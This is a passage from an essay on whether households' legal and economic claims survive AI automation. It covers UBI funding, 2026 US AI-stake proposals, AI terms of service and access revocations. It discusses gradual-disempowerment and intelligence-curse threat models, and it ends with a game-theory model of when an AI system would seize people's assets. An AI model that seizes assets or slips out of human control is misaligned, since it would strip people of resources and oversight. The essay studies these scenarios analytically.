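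Neither reply fully answers the objection, which is more about power than about what the payment is called. Hunter-gatherers can punish a hunter who won't share, and South Africa's poor can vote, so Ferguson's claimants could make some trouble if they were refused. His argument gives people a good reason to demand a share but no way to enforce that demand.

But the objection applies to private wealth too. A person living on dividends, with no job and no weapons, also depends on stronger parties choosing not to take the shares. If that dependence makes a UBI charity, then respecting the shareholder's title is also charity. Mowshowitz can accept this, since he also doubts that property rights would survive, but then his objection gives people no reason to prefer private savings to public payments.

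What happens when nobody acts may matter more. Shares stay with their owner unless someone takes them. A permanently funded payment also continues until the legislature repeals it, while one that needs a new vote every year stops if the vote fails. People with little influence would do better with a claim that others must act to end.

### Whether the state could pay

A right to a payment is also worth only what the state can collect. Growiec and colleagues set out the arithmetic in a simple model of an economy where AI can do every essential task. Software copies itself cheaply, so computers and robots become the scarce input, and their share of income rises towards 100%. With no wages, no foreign owners and a single tax rate, their equation for a household's income reduces to:

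income = (1 − τ) × r × k + t

If the state taxed capital income at 30% and divided all the revenue equally, a household with no capital would get 30% of the average income, however rich the economy became. If a statute instead fixed the payment at $20,000, that household would fall further behind the average every year the economy grew. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either universal basic capital or a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

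They also note that it makes no difference to people in a given country whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take the profits, because the income leaves the domestic population either way. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, so even in the peaceful future he describes, families without capital would need a state that could tax AIs.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the computer scientist Leonard Wossnig (2026) models a country like Britain that uses AI owned by American or Chinese companies. In the simulation, much of the profit leaves the country as a licence fee, equal to about an eighth of national output in the cautious version. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss this fee, but a levy on the AI company's local sales, or on the fee as it crosses the border, captures it. Without such a levy, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the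 country's capital.

In Wossnig's model, if a state promises a UBI on too narrow a tax base, its debt eventually grows faster than its economy. Solvency depends on whether taxes are adequate, not on who owns the machines. Wossnig stresses that the results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a Briton could hold a valid entitlement that the government has no money to pay. A sovereign wealth fund would help if it bought foreign AI shares early, because the state would receive dividends regardless of where the companies paid tax.

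### What the current American plans would give people

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies talked more about giving people a stake in AI than about giving them a regular income. President Donald Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means spreading ownership before the income arrives, instead of taxing that income afterwards. The legal rights behind these plans vary widely.

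OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake, but the proposal does not yet give anyone a right to anything. The fund is one of the ideas that accompany *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and the company calls those ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to a passage quoted by Futurism, returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", but policymakers and companies would still have to work out where the money would come from.

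OpenAI has also discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start the fund, in talks with White House officials that had gone on for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The donation was still under discussion in July, when Abdullahi (2026) published *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A month earlier, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for such a stake existed. At that $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would receive about $6 a year.

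Sanders proposed a much larger plan in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate on June 18, 2026. It would levy a one-time tax on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, which they would pay with half of their shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year.

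That $1,000 would use up the entire annual payout, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the payout would also fund "other measures", including health care, education and housing. The money would go to the Treasury, and the summary includes no guarantee of a fixed amount for anyone. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill authorises annual appropriations, so Congress would apparently have to approve the money each year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

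The tax act of 2025 already provides investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts. Cirrone (2026) reported in *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* that the Treasury has opened one for every eligible child under 18 with a valid Social Security number, about 70 million in all. The account belongs to the child, and the law generally bars withdrawals before the year in which the child turns 18. After that, the owner can sell the investments or leave them to someone else. On the four questions, this is close to ordinary share ownership, though a parent has to claim the account through an app before the child can benefit.

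The amounts are tiny: the accounts held just over $9 billion in late November, or about $130 per child (Newsroom America, *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion*, 2026). Relatives and friends had contributed about $1 billion of that, and the rest came from the government and large donors. Elon Musk and his company SpaceX also plan to give two shares to every active account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026). This is philanthropy until the shares arrive and become the child's property.

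Only children born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for the government's $1,000 contribution. Children born later can have an account but won't get the $1,000 unless Congress extends the offer. If the $1,000 grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18 and would then bring in about $120 a year.

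## The case that claims decay when people are no longer needed

Every plan in the previous section depends on a legislature continuing to pay people whose work it doesn't need. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last. They argue that people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

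### Voting, buying and being needed

AI researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions. They think people keep institutions aligned deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and also without intending to, because an institution that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underrate, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

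In one of their examples, people in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and they can pay for it because someone needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and consumers have that money mainly because they can do useful work.

If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and they also lose much of the influence they exert through strikes, boycotts and votes. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who has already replaced them. A boycott costs a company little once ordinary households buy only a small part of what it sells. Votes still count, but the government no longer needs the voters' cooperation between elections.

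Kulveit and colleagues add that some industries already profit from harming people, and could do so more efficiently with capable AI workers. Problems in one institution also spread to others, because a company that earns more can lobby for looser rules and then earn even more. In their view, people would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

People can be replaced even if nobody wants it to happen. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, and firms pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for AI workers. People also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which speeds up their replacement.

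### Taxes, soldiers and clerks

A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to want them educated, healthy and productive. Kulveit and colleagues follow Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for money, labour and military service. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, a government would gain more from a new power station than from a new school. Oil-funded states, the nearest existing comparison, have a mixed record.

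Taxes on capital and on AI companies would fund public payments, but they would also free the government from needing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden: redistribution solves the income problem by making people depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts this diagnosis but still favours a tax on AI use, and urges governments to pass one before they lose the incentive to. The urgency makes sense, but an early tax secures only the revenue, because a later legislature can keep the tax and spend the money on something else.

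Citizens also supply the state's soldiers and police. A government that recruits its army from the population can't treat people too badly, because the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. Citizens can also threaten mass protest or revolution. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for willing soldiers, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

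Law also depends on officials using judgement when they apply rules, and on most citizens paying their taxes and obeying the law without being forced. AI systems that drafted statutes, decided cases and sent out payments could do much of the officials' work better. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. But no human clerk or judge would be there to object to a bad rule, and the law might grow too complicated for anyone to use without help.

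Of the three, security forces probably matter most. A government that no longer taxed wages but still relied on human soldiers and clerks would have to keep them and their families content, and they are already a large group. A family's claims would be safer if the civil service and the army were automated last, but military competition pushes governments to automate the army early.

### Rich without influence, then poor

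Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in its direction. Growth is fast, services are cheap, and people live on dividends or a universal basic income. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

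*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, which it scores from 0 to 1. A family could therefore hold valid shares, votes and entitlements while the score was close to zero. A low score describes limited influence at one moment, and the loss becomes permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by every official measure. AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people because selling to machines was more profitable. Some things would still be abundant, including entertainment and perhaps drugs that make people feel good, so someone who couldn't pay for heating could have unlimited films to watch.

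David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, described how the first stage might lead to the second in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger comes when some basic resource runs short. He imagines a family living contentedly on one acre, and a government that starts to regard this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and sunlight could run millions of virtual beings.

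The second stage depends on more assumptions than the first. Growth has to continue until land or energy becomes scarce, and people's incomes have to fall behind its price. If the economy became a thousand times larger, today's entire world output would be 0.1% of the total. Owners or governments might give up that much quite easily. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting some small rent forever, though he thinks they would be in a very vulnerable position.

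### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what powerful people and organisations gain from looking after everyone else. Drago and Laine think states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can remove leaders from power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour eliminates the first reason. Those who earn their money from AI then have little incentive to pay for schools, salaries or a welfare state. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty.

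*The Intelligence Curse* challenges the common argument that some jobs will survive because people will always want human teachers. It grants that parents would want them, but questions who would pay. A state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay the fees.

Drago and Laine also offer a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If AI taxes grew towards shares like these in other countries, their argument implies that support for schools and welfare would weaken in the following years. This makes their argument easier to test than the claim that institutions are drifting.

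Laine had made part of the case in an earlier essay about capital after AGI, later a chapter of the series. Money is a poor substitute for talent today because gifted people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI talent can be copied, so anyone with enough money could buy as much of it as they wanted. People who started without capital would lose their main way of gaining it, and whoever was rich when AI took over the work might keep that position permanently.

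Poverty was not Laine's main worry in that essay. He thought governments could well use AI wealth to pay everyone an income, and that the best case might resemble a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. The later chapters are gloomier, predicting that states following their incentives would cut public funding and that most people would at best rely on charity.

Both arguments start from the idea that people's usefulness has protected them. Both cite *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that competition forces states to adopt whatever social structure makes them strongest, whether or not it is good for their people. The two arguments differ over who ends up in control. Drago and Laine describe elites who keep the gains, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think the elites could also lose control, with ministers and chief executives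 approving AI systems' decisions that they no longer understand.

The difference matters to a family trying to protect its income mostly because it affects what the family could do. If a small group were keeping the money, the family could at least try to organise against them, bargain with them or sue them. If institutions drifted with nobody in charge, even a sympathetic president might be unable to help.

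### How the household could lose without a seizure

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Drago and Laine describe how the process would affect a single family, but American law already allows much of it, as the household in the first section shows.

The family's pension has two parts, the monthly state payment and the private annuity. Suppose the state payment starts at 30% of average income and rises with average income. To save money, the legislature links it to consumer prices instead. If average income grows 5% a year faster than prices, the payment is worth about 11% of average income after 20 years and about 4% after 40. The family can still buy what it bought before, so this is relative disempowerment.

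The family becomes poorer in absolute terms if the price index doesn't match what it needs to buy. Say housing and power make up a quarter of the index and rise by 8% in a year, while everything else gets 3% cheaper because AI produces it. The index then falls slightly, so the family's payment doesn't increase. But if the family spends half its money on housing and power, its costs rise by 2.5%. If this happened every year, the family would be ruined even though the agency had paid everything the statute required.

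The annuity is harder for the legislature to cut, but its protections can still weaken through neglect. If an American insurer fails, a state guaranty association takes over its annuities, up to $250,000 per person in most states. The legislature could leave that limit unchanged indefinitely. It could also let insurers hold riskier assets, which would make failure more likely without changing the family's contract.

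Property taxes could force the family to sell its house. At a rate of 1%, the family owes $4,000 a year on a house worth $400,000. If data centres bid up nearby land until the plot is worth $4 million, the bill rises to $40,000, and a family without wages will probably have to sell. It gets the full price, so it is much better off than a tenant would be. But if land has risen just as much everywhere people want to live, the money buys only a similar plot with a similar tax bill. A regulator could add to the pressure by letting the power company charge homes whatever data centres are willing to pay.

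Court access could weaken in the same piecemeal way. The legislature raises filing fees, shortens deadlines and lets an AI system conduct hearings, all to clear a backlog. The family keeps its right to contest an agency's decision, but the rules are so intricate that it needs AI help to prepare a case. It gets that help from the free service, so even its strongest claims depend on something the company can withdraw at any time.

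The Constitution offers little protection here, because ordinary property taxes and zoning rules seldom count as taking a house. The owners Assadi relies on to resist seizures might not object, since none of these changes looks like an attack on property in general and many would have sensible reasons behind them.

Laws change like this today, and people often change them back. After rising house prices pushed up Californians' property taxes in the 1970s, voters passed Proposition 13 in 1978. It capped the tax at 1% of a property's assessed value and generally limited increases in that value to 2% a year until the property was sold. A Californian in the household's position would still be paying close to the old bill. The case for decay therefore depends on whether voters could still reverse such changes after governments stopped needing them.

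### Whether voters would act in time

Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, thinks people could respond to a gradual loss of power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, he points out that a sudden coup or AI takeover might leave no time to respond, while a gradual problem gives people years to understand it and AI tools to help fix it. People would also have a strong reason to stop it if everyone were losing power.

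The second point is weaker than it looks, because Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few people would keep their power, and those people would have no such reason. He estimates that all humans losing power while AI systems are technically aligned is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

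Davidson also thinks humans would keep most of the income even if AI systems earned wages. Competition might hold those wages down, and governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth. It offers little reassurance to a household with a few shares, and he accepts that ownership would probably become very concentrated.

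Kulveit answers this kind of reply in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post from February 2025. He says that when people hear about the loss of economic power, they tend to answer that the state will redistribute. When he explains why the state might stop caring, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises cultural change, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they all rely on institutions that would be losing their need for people at the same time.

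The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives an answer of this kind. It proposes that AI agents act through a new type of company, and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies, in part, that the remedies will have to be political. That may be correct, but Kulveit asks why politics would still work.

Duvenaud expects people to keep voting but find that it changes little. In his interview with Wiblin, he predicts that politicians will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, then find no workable way to do so because of competition with other countries. He also expects politics to become harsher. With 30% or 40% of people out of work and free to protest all day, a government might restrict civil liberties to survive. When people compete for a fixed pool of public money, each group gains by arguing that some other group deserves less.

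Wiblin noticed a tension in this, since people seem to lose their political power by becoming such effective activists. Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this. But a government that has to repress millions of protesters is still afraid of them, and paying them might be cheaper. Duvenaud's prediction seems to require police who don't depend on the public, so the argument again depends on the automation of force.

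Competition between countries is a more general obstacle. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed AI to fund a universal basic income could fall behind states that didn't. Wossnig's simulation gives a rough idea of how far. In one version, AI owners respond to a levy by supplying less AI, and output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, though the levy still raises almost the same share of output. A country could live with being a fifth poorer, but it is less clear that it could safely be a fifth weaker than a hostile neighbour, which the simulation doesn't cover.

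Another reply is that institutions have inertia, so courts, constitutions and habits of voting don't disappear just because an incentive has changed. Drago and Laine accept this for the short run but think institutions eventually follow incentives. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost every society towards hierarchy, while industry rewarded states that had educated workers and free scientists. In another example they take from *Anarchy as Architect*, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite with chariots could have weapons made of it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth spread out again.

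These examples suggest where institutions end up, but they are a weaker guide to how fast they get there, since such changes took generations or longer. Two adults with a pension might not live to see it decay, but their child has more reason to worry. AI is also spreading faster than iron did, so the decay may come sooner this time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues, and several others with similar accounts, assume AI progress continues without interruption while everything around it erodes. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could stop that progress. This would give people time, and perhaps a chance to rebuild their influence, but it wouldn't bring back the need for work that AI could already do.

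Duvenaud's best historical comparison, to English kings who once held great power and ended up as figureheads, has a related problem. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove James II from the throne, so the kings hardly drifted quietly out of power. The example does show that a legal position can outlast the power behind it, but it also suggests that people who hold power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

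### Whose adviser it is

AI might also strengthen people's position. Kulveit and colleagues list, among their possible remedies, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and Davidson thinks many oversight problems could be solved if everyone had one. The household's delegate could read each bill, notice the change to the price index and tell the family which candidate opposed it. Millions of delegates could organise a campaign much faster than Californians did in 1978. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. A legislature or court would then have a better chance of checking what the executive's systems were doing.

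In his post, Kulveit asks how each person would get such an adviser. The most capable systems will probably come from a large company or a government, and the process that produces them will shape whose interests they serve. He thinks a fairly radical transfer of power to individuals would have to happen before an ordinary person could have a superhuman AI that answers to them alone.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models now, suggests that trouble could start well before full automation. It expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that fits human values less well, important work could move away from what people want even while a person is nominally in charge. Researchers can already study this loss, which is smaller and more reversible than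 the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. They can't yet test the larger claim directly, because no state has stopped needing its people.

Drago and Laine propose changing who controls AI before people lose their leverage. In the short term they want AI that extends what people can do, and in the long term AI that answers to individual users. They also want democratic institutions strong enough to survive the change, and better defences against AI catastrophes, because people often cite the fear of catastrophe to argue for central control. Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such measures cost, the more companies and states gain by getting around them.

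## The case that access would be enough

A family whose claims had decayed could still live well if the things it needed cost almost nothing. Some people building AI expect prices to fall that low, and if they are right, it would hardly matter who held legal title to what.

### No title to the air

David Hume gave the basic argument in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. People need air and water more than almost anything else, yet nobody claims them as private property, because anyone who loses some can take more. Hume thought people invented rules of property only because most things are scarce, and would not have done so if nature supplied everything without limit.

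Elon Musk forecasts something close to Hume's thought experiment. He predicts a "universal high income" and "no shortage of goods or services", according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, and once put the chance of this at 80%. He concludes that people needn't save. In January 2026 he said that within five years even people without savings would get better medical care than anyone can get now, Fortune (2026) reported. In his forecast, as Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* explains it, robots and AI would produce so much that prices would fall to what everyone could afford.

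The word "income" is odd here, because nobody would need an income if goods were free. If goods were only cheap, people would still need one, and somebody would have to pay it, which again means public transfers.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made proposals that sound similar but would give people more than access. In 2024 he imagined a "universal basic compute" in which everybody gets a slice of a future model's computing power and "they can use it, they can resell it", TechSpot reported. A slice that people can resell is closer to property than to a free service. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025) describes Altman's "compute budget", which could be either property or a free service, depending on who could cancel it. By 2026 Altman seems to have decided that people need a stake. The commentator Weeks quotes him as wanting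 "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities".

The abundance argument requires only that replacing a thing cost less than defending a claim to it, even if the thing isn't free. This is why people don't sue over a stolen pencil. But air is also hard to cut off from one person, whereas an AI service could become as cheap as air and someone could still cut off a person's access. People do want rights over air when others can pollute it, and the US Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters.

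### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Falling AI prices are the best evidence for the abundance view. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, and two years later the decline has slowed to a little under fivefold a year.

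Measures that cover more of the market show a slower decline in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared list prices across the models on sale, instead of following the cheapest, and estimated that the price of a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Its price index didn't fall during 2026, and its data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

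Even a 40% annual fall in price would be enough if it lasted. After a decade, AI as good as today's $240-a-year subscription would cost about $1.50 a year. But as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may come from a subsidy that they could end.

Customers benefit from falling prices mainly by switching models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given capability fell 71% a year, while the use-weighted price of models already on the market rose about 11% a year. The companies behind two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised their promotional prices after people adopted the models.

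These price declines are for a fixed level of ability, while the best AI has been getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the increase at 3- to 18-fold a year. A family doesn't need the newest model to teach a child fractions or explain a rash, but it might need one to contest a decision that an agency made with the newest model. The family could lose that dispute if it relied on last year's AI, even if that AI were nearly free.

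### What robots can't make more of

Cheap AI lowers the price of other things only to the extent that labour and know-how make them expensive. Lessons, films and medical advice are mostly know-how, so their prices could fall close to zero. Food, heating and medicine also take energy and materials. Anyone with the file can copy an AI model, but even a copied model has to run on a chip that somebody else could be using, and when chips are short the provider decides who waits.

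Land is the clearest exception. Suppose the household's $400,000 house stands on a plot worth $160,000. If robots cut the cost of building by 90%, a similar house next door would cost $184,000, and land would make up 87% of the price. Even if construction were free and land prices did not rise, the house would still cost $160,000.

Semafor joked that everyone would live in a penthouse in Musk's future. Robots could build many more towers, but penthouses and desirable locations would still be limited, because each tower would have one top floor and only so many could stand beside a park or near a relative's home.

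Hume wrote that in a large, fertile country with few inhabitants, people treat land much as they treat air. That changes when the country fills up, because a person who loses a field can no longer find another as good. Informal access to land can last a long time where nobody else wants it, but the household's plot is near other people and may be a good site for a data centre.

### What users agree to

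Companies already provide access to AI under written terms, which give a fair idea of what a family relying on that access would hold. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI outside Europe | OpenAI in Europe |
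|---|---|---|---|
| When can the company end a user's access? | At any time; it names breach of the terms and legal duties, but can end a paid plan for any other reason | If it determines that the user broke the terms, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause risk or harm | On the same grounds, but only "acting reasonably and objectively" |
| Must it warn the user? | No | It makes no general promise | It must make reasonable efforts, with exceptions |
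| Where can the user take a dispute? | Courts in San Francisco | Individual arbitration or small claims court, unless the user opts out of arbitration within 30 days | The user's local courts |
| What is the most it will pay in damages? | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No fixed cap for consumers |
| Can the user transfer the account? | Only with the company's consent | No | No |

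OpenAI's list of grounds for suspension looks a little like the protection Wisconsin gave tenured teachers. But those teachers got written charges, while OpenAI decides for itself whether someone's use "could cause risk or harm". Suspended users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's service can appeal only to the company that suspended them. Anthropic's *Account Ban Appeal* form has warned that replies would be slower than normal.

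Paying helps somewhat, because Anthropic refunds the unused part of a subscription bought on its website if it ends the subscription for a reason other than a breach. The companies also don't accept the role that the household gives them. OpenAI tells users not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, so the child couldn't have an account there.

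The European terms are the most encouraging part of the table for people who think access could be enough. A user in Lyon has a stronger claim than a user in Ohio to the same service from the same company, though neither owns any part of the company. European consumer law probably explains most of the difference.

American law has done something similar for electricity. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court applied the test from *Roth* to a city-owned utility. Tennessee law let the utility disconnect customers only for cause, so customers had a legitimate claim to continued service, and the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill before cutting them off. A legislature could put similar duties on private AI companies. Access would then be a formal claim to a service as long as the law remained in force.

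### Refusals so far

AI companies have already withdrawn access to models that people relied on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and complained, and the company restored it within days, but only for paying users. It removed the model again in February 2026. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf.

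Other refusals depend on where people live or who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude countries under US embargo. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies majority-owned from China and other unsupported places, wherever those companies operated. Meta released its Llama 4 models for download in April 2025 under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the European Union. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. This was sensible, since attackers could have used the model too, but anyone who wasn't selected had no claim to access.

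Evidence about individual bans is weaker because it comes mostly from the people banned. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from paying Claude users who said they had lost their accounts without warning, one just after renewing for 12 months. An Anthropic employee replied that the company hadn't changed its policy. OpenAI has admitted suspending some accounts by mistake, and some of the affected users said automated replies had rejected their appeals almost immediately, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*.

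A user who lost access to Google's Gemini, apparently for connecting through an outside tool, posted an *Appeal* on the company's forum. The user apologises for an unintentional breach and lists the steps they have taken to fix it, in the tone of a tenant who has no lease and relies on the landlord's goodwill.

A ban can also affect services other than AI. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google may respond to repeated violations by restricting a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photographs. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and lets them appeal.

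### Books that people thought they had bought

People have had longer experience with digital books, games and films, where access looks like ownership. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish it. Amazon refunded the price. When Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, the books its customers had bought stopped working, and it also gave refunds. Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, which made the game unplayable, and then removed it from buyers' libraries.

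For *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"* (2017), Aaron Perzanowski and Chris Jay Hoofnagle built a fictitious online shop and surveyed nearly 1,300 American consumers about what they thought they were getting. A large share believed that clicking "buy now" gave them the same rights to keep, lend and resell a digital copy as they would have with a physical one. People also said they would pay more for those rights, so they don't seem indifferent to ownership, even of something as cheap as an e-book. A short, plain notice on the product page greatly reduced the confusion.

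California adopted much the same remedy. Since January 2025, sellers there can't use the word "buy" for a digital good they could later revoke unless they tell customers they are getting a licence or have them acknowledge that they are. The law exempts goods that people can download permanently and use offline. It requires accurate labels but still lets the seller take the book back.

Defenders of access could reasonably say that Amazon's deletion did little harm, since customers got their money back and could buy Orwell elsewhere the same day. But one customer, a high-school student, had been taking notes on his copy, and once the book was gone the notes no longer referred to anything. He sued, and Amazon settled. An AI account that has handled a family's health, schooling and paperwork for ten years contains much more than notes, and Anthropic's terms let the company delete that material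 when it closes an account.

### If one company refuses

The usual answer to the worry about losing access is that providers compete. Zhu's data cover 86 providers and more than 3,000 models, so a family that one company turns away can try another. Workers without job protection have long relied in a similar way on being able to find another employer.

AI also has an advantage over jobs, because people can download some models and run them at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A family that has downloaded a model doesn't need anyone's continuing permission to use it. This is the closest AI comes to being freely available like air, although the family still has to own a computer and pay for electricity.

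Competition normally depends on customers having money, and a household without wages or much capital may not have any. But if basic AI cost $1 per person per year, serving all eight billion people would cost $8 billion, slightly less than 5% of what the OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth at the end of 2025. One government or one rich donor could pay for everyone, and if that donor lost interest, another could step in. Depending on goodwill is therefore much less dangerous for services this cheap than it would be for rent.

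The reply is weaker where many sellers depend on a few suppliers. Windsurf's customers could choose among coding tools, but several ran on the same few models. The reply also doesn't hold for land, because a second landlord can't offer the same plot and, in a crowded city, may not offer anything the family can afford.

Switching providers gives no protection when every provider obeys the same authority. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In November he told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel he had booked in France. Switching to another American company would not have helped, because the same sanctions bound them all. If he had already downloaded an AI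 model, it would have kept working.

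## When a stronger party trades and when it takes

A company loses almost nothing by closing one judge's accounts, but it could lose a great deal by defying the US government. Much of the disagreement in the previous sections depends on comparisons like this, in which a party that could take what people have (an AI system, its owners or a government that uses it) weighs what it would gain against what it would lose. Game theorists have several models of that choice. The models reach different answers mainly because they assume different things about what people could still offer, withhold or destroy.

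### The price of one seizure

Assadi's argument that robbing one group of owners frightens the rest fits a simple repeated game. Suppose an AI system can seize people's assets once and gain G. With probability p, everyone else who deals with the system stops trusting it, which costs it L in every later year. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience: at d = 0.95, something due next year is worth 95% of the same thing today. Seizing then pays if:

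G > p × L × d / (1 − d)

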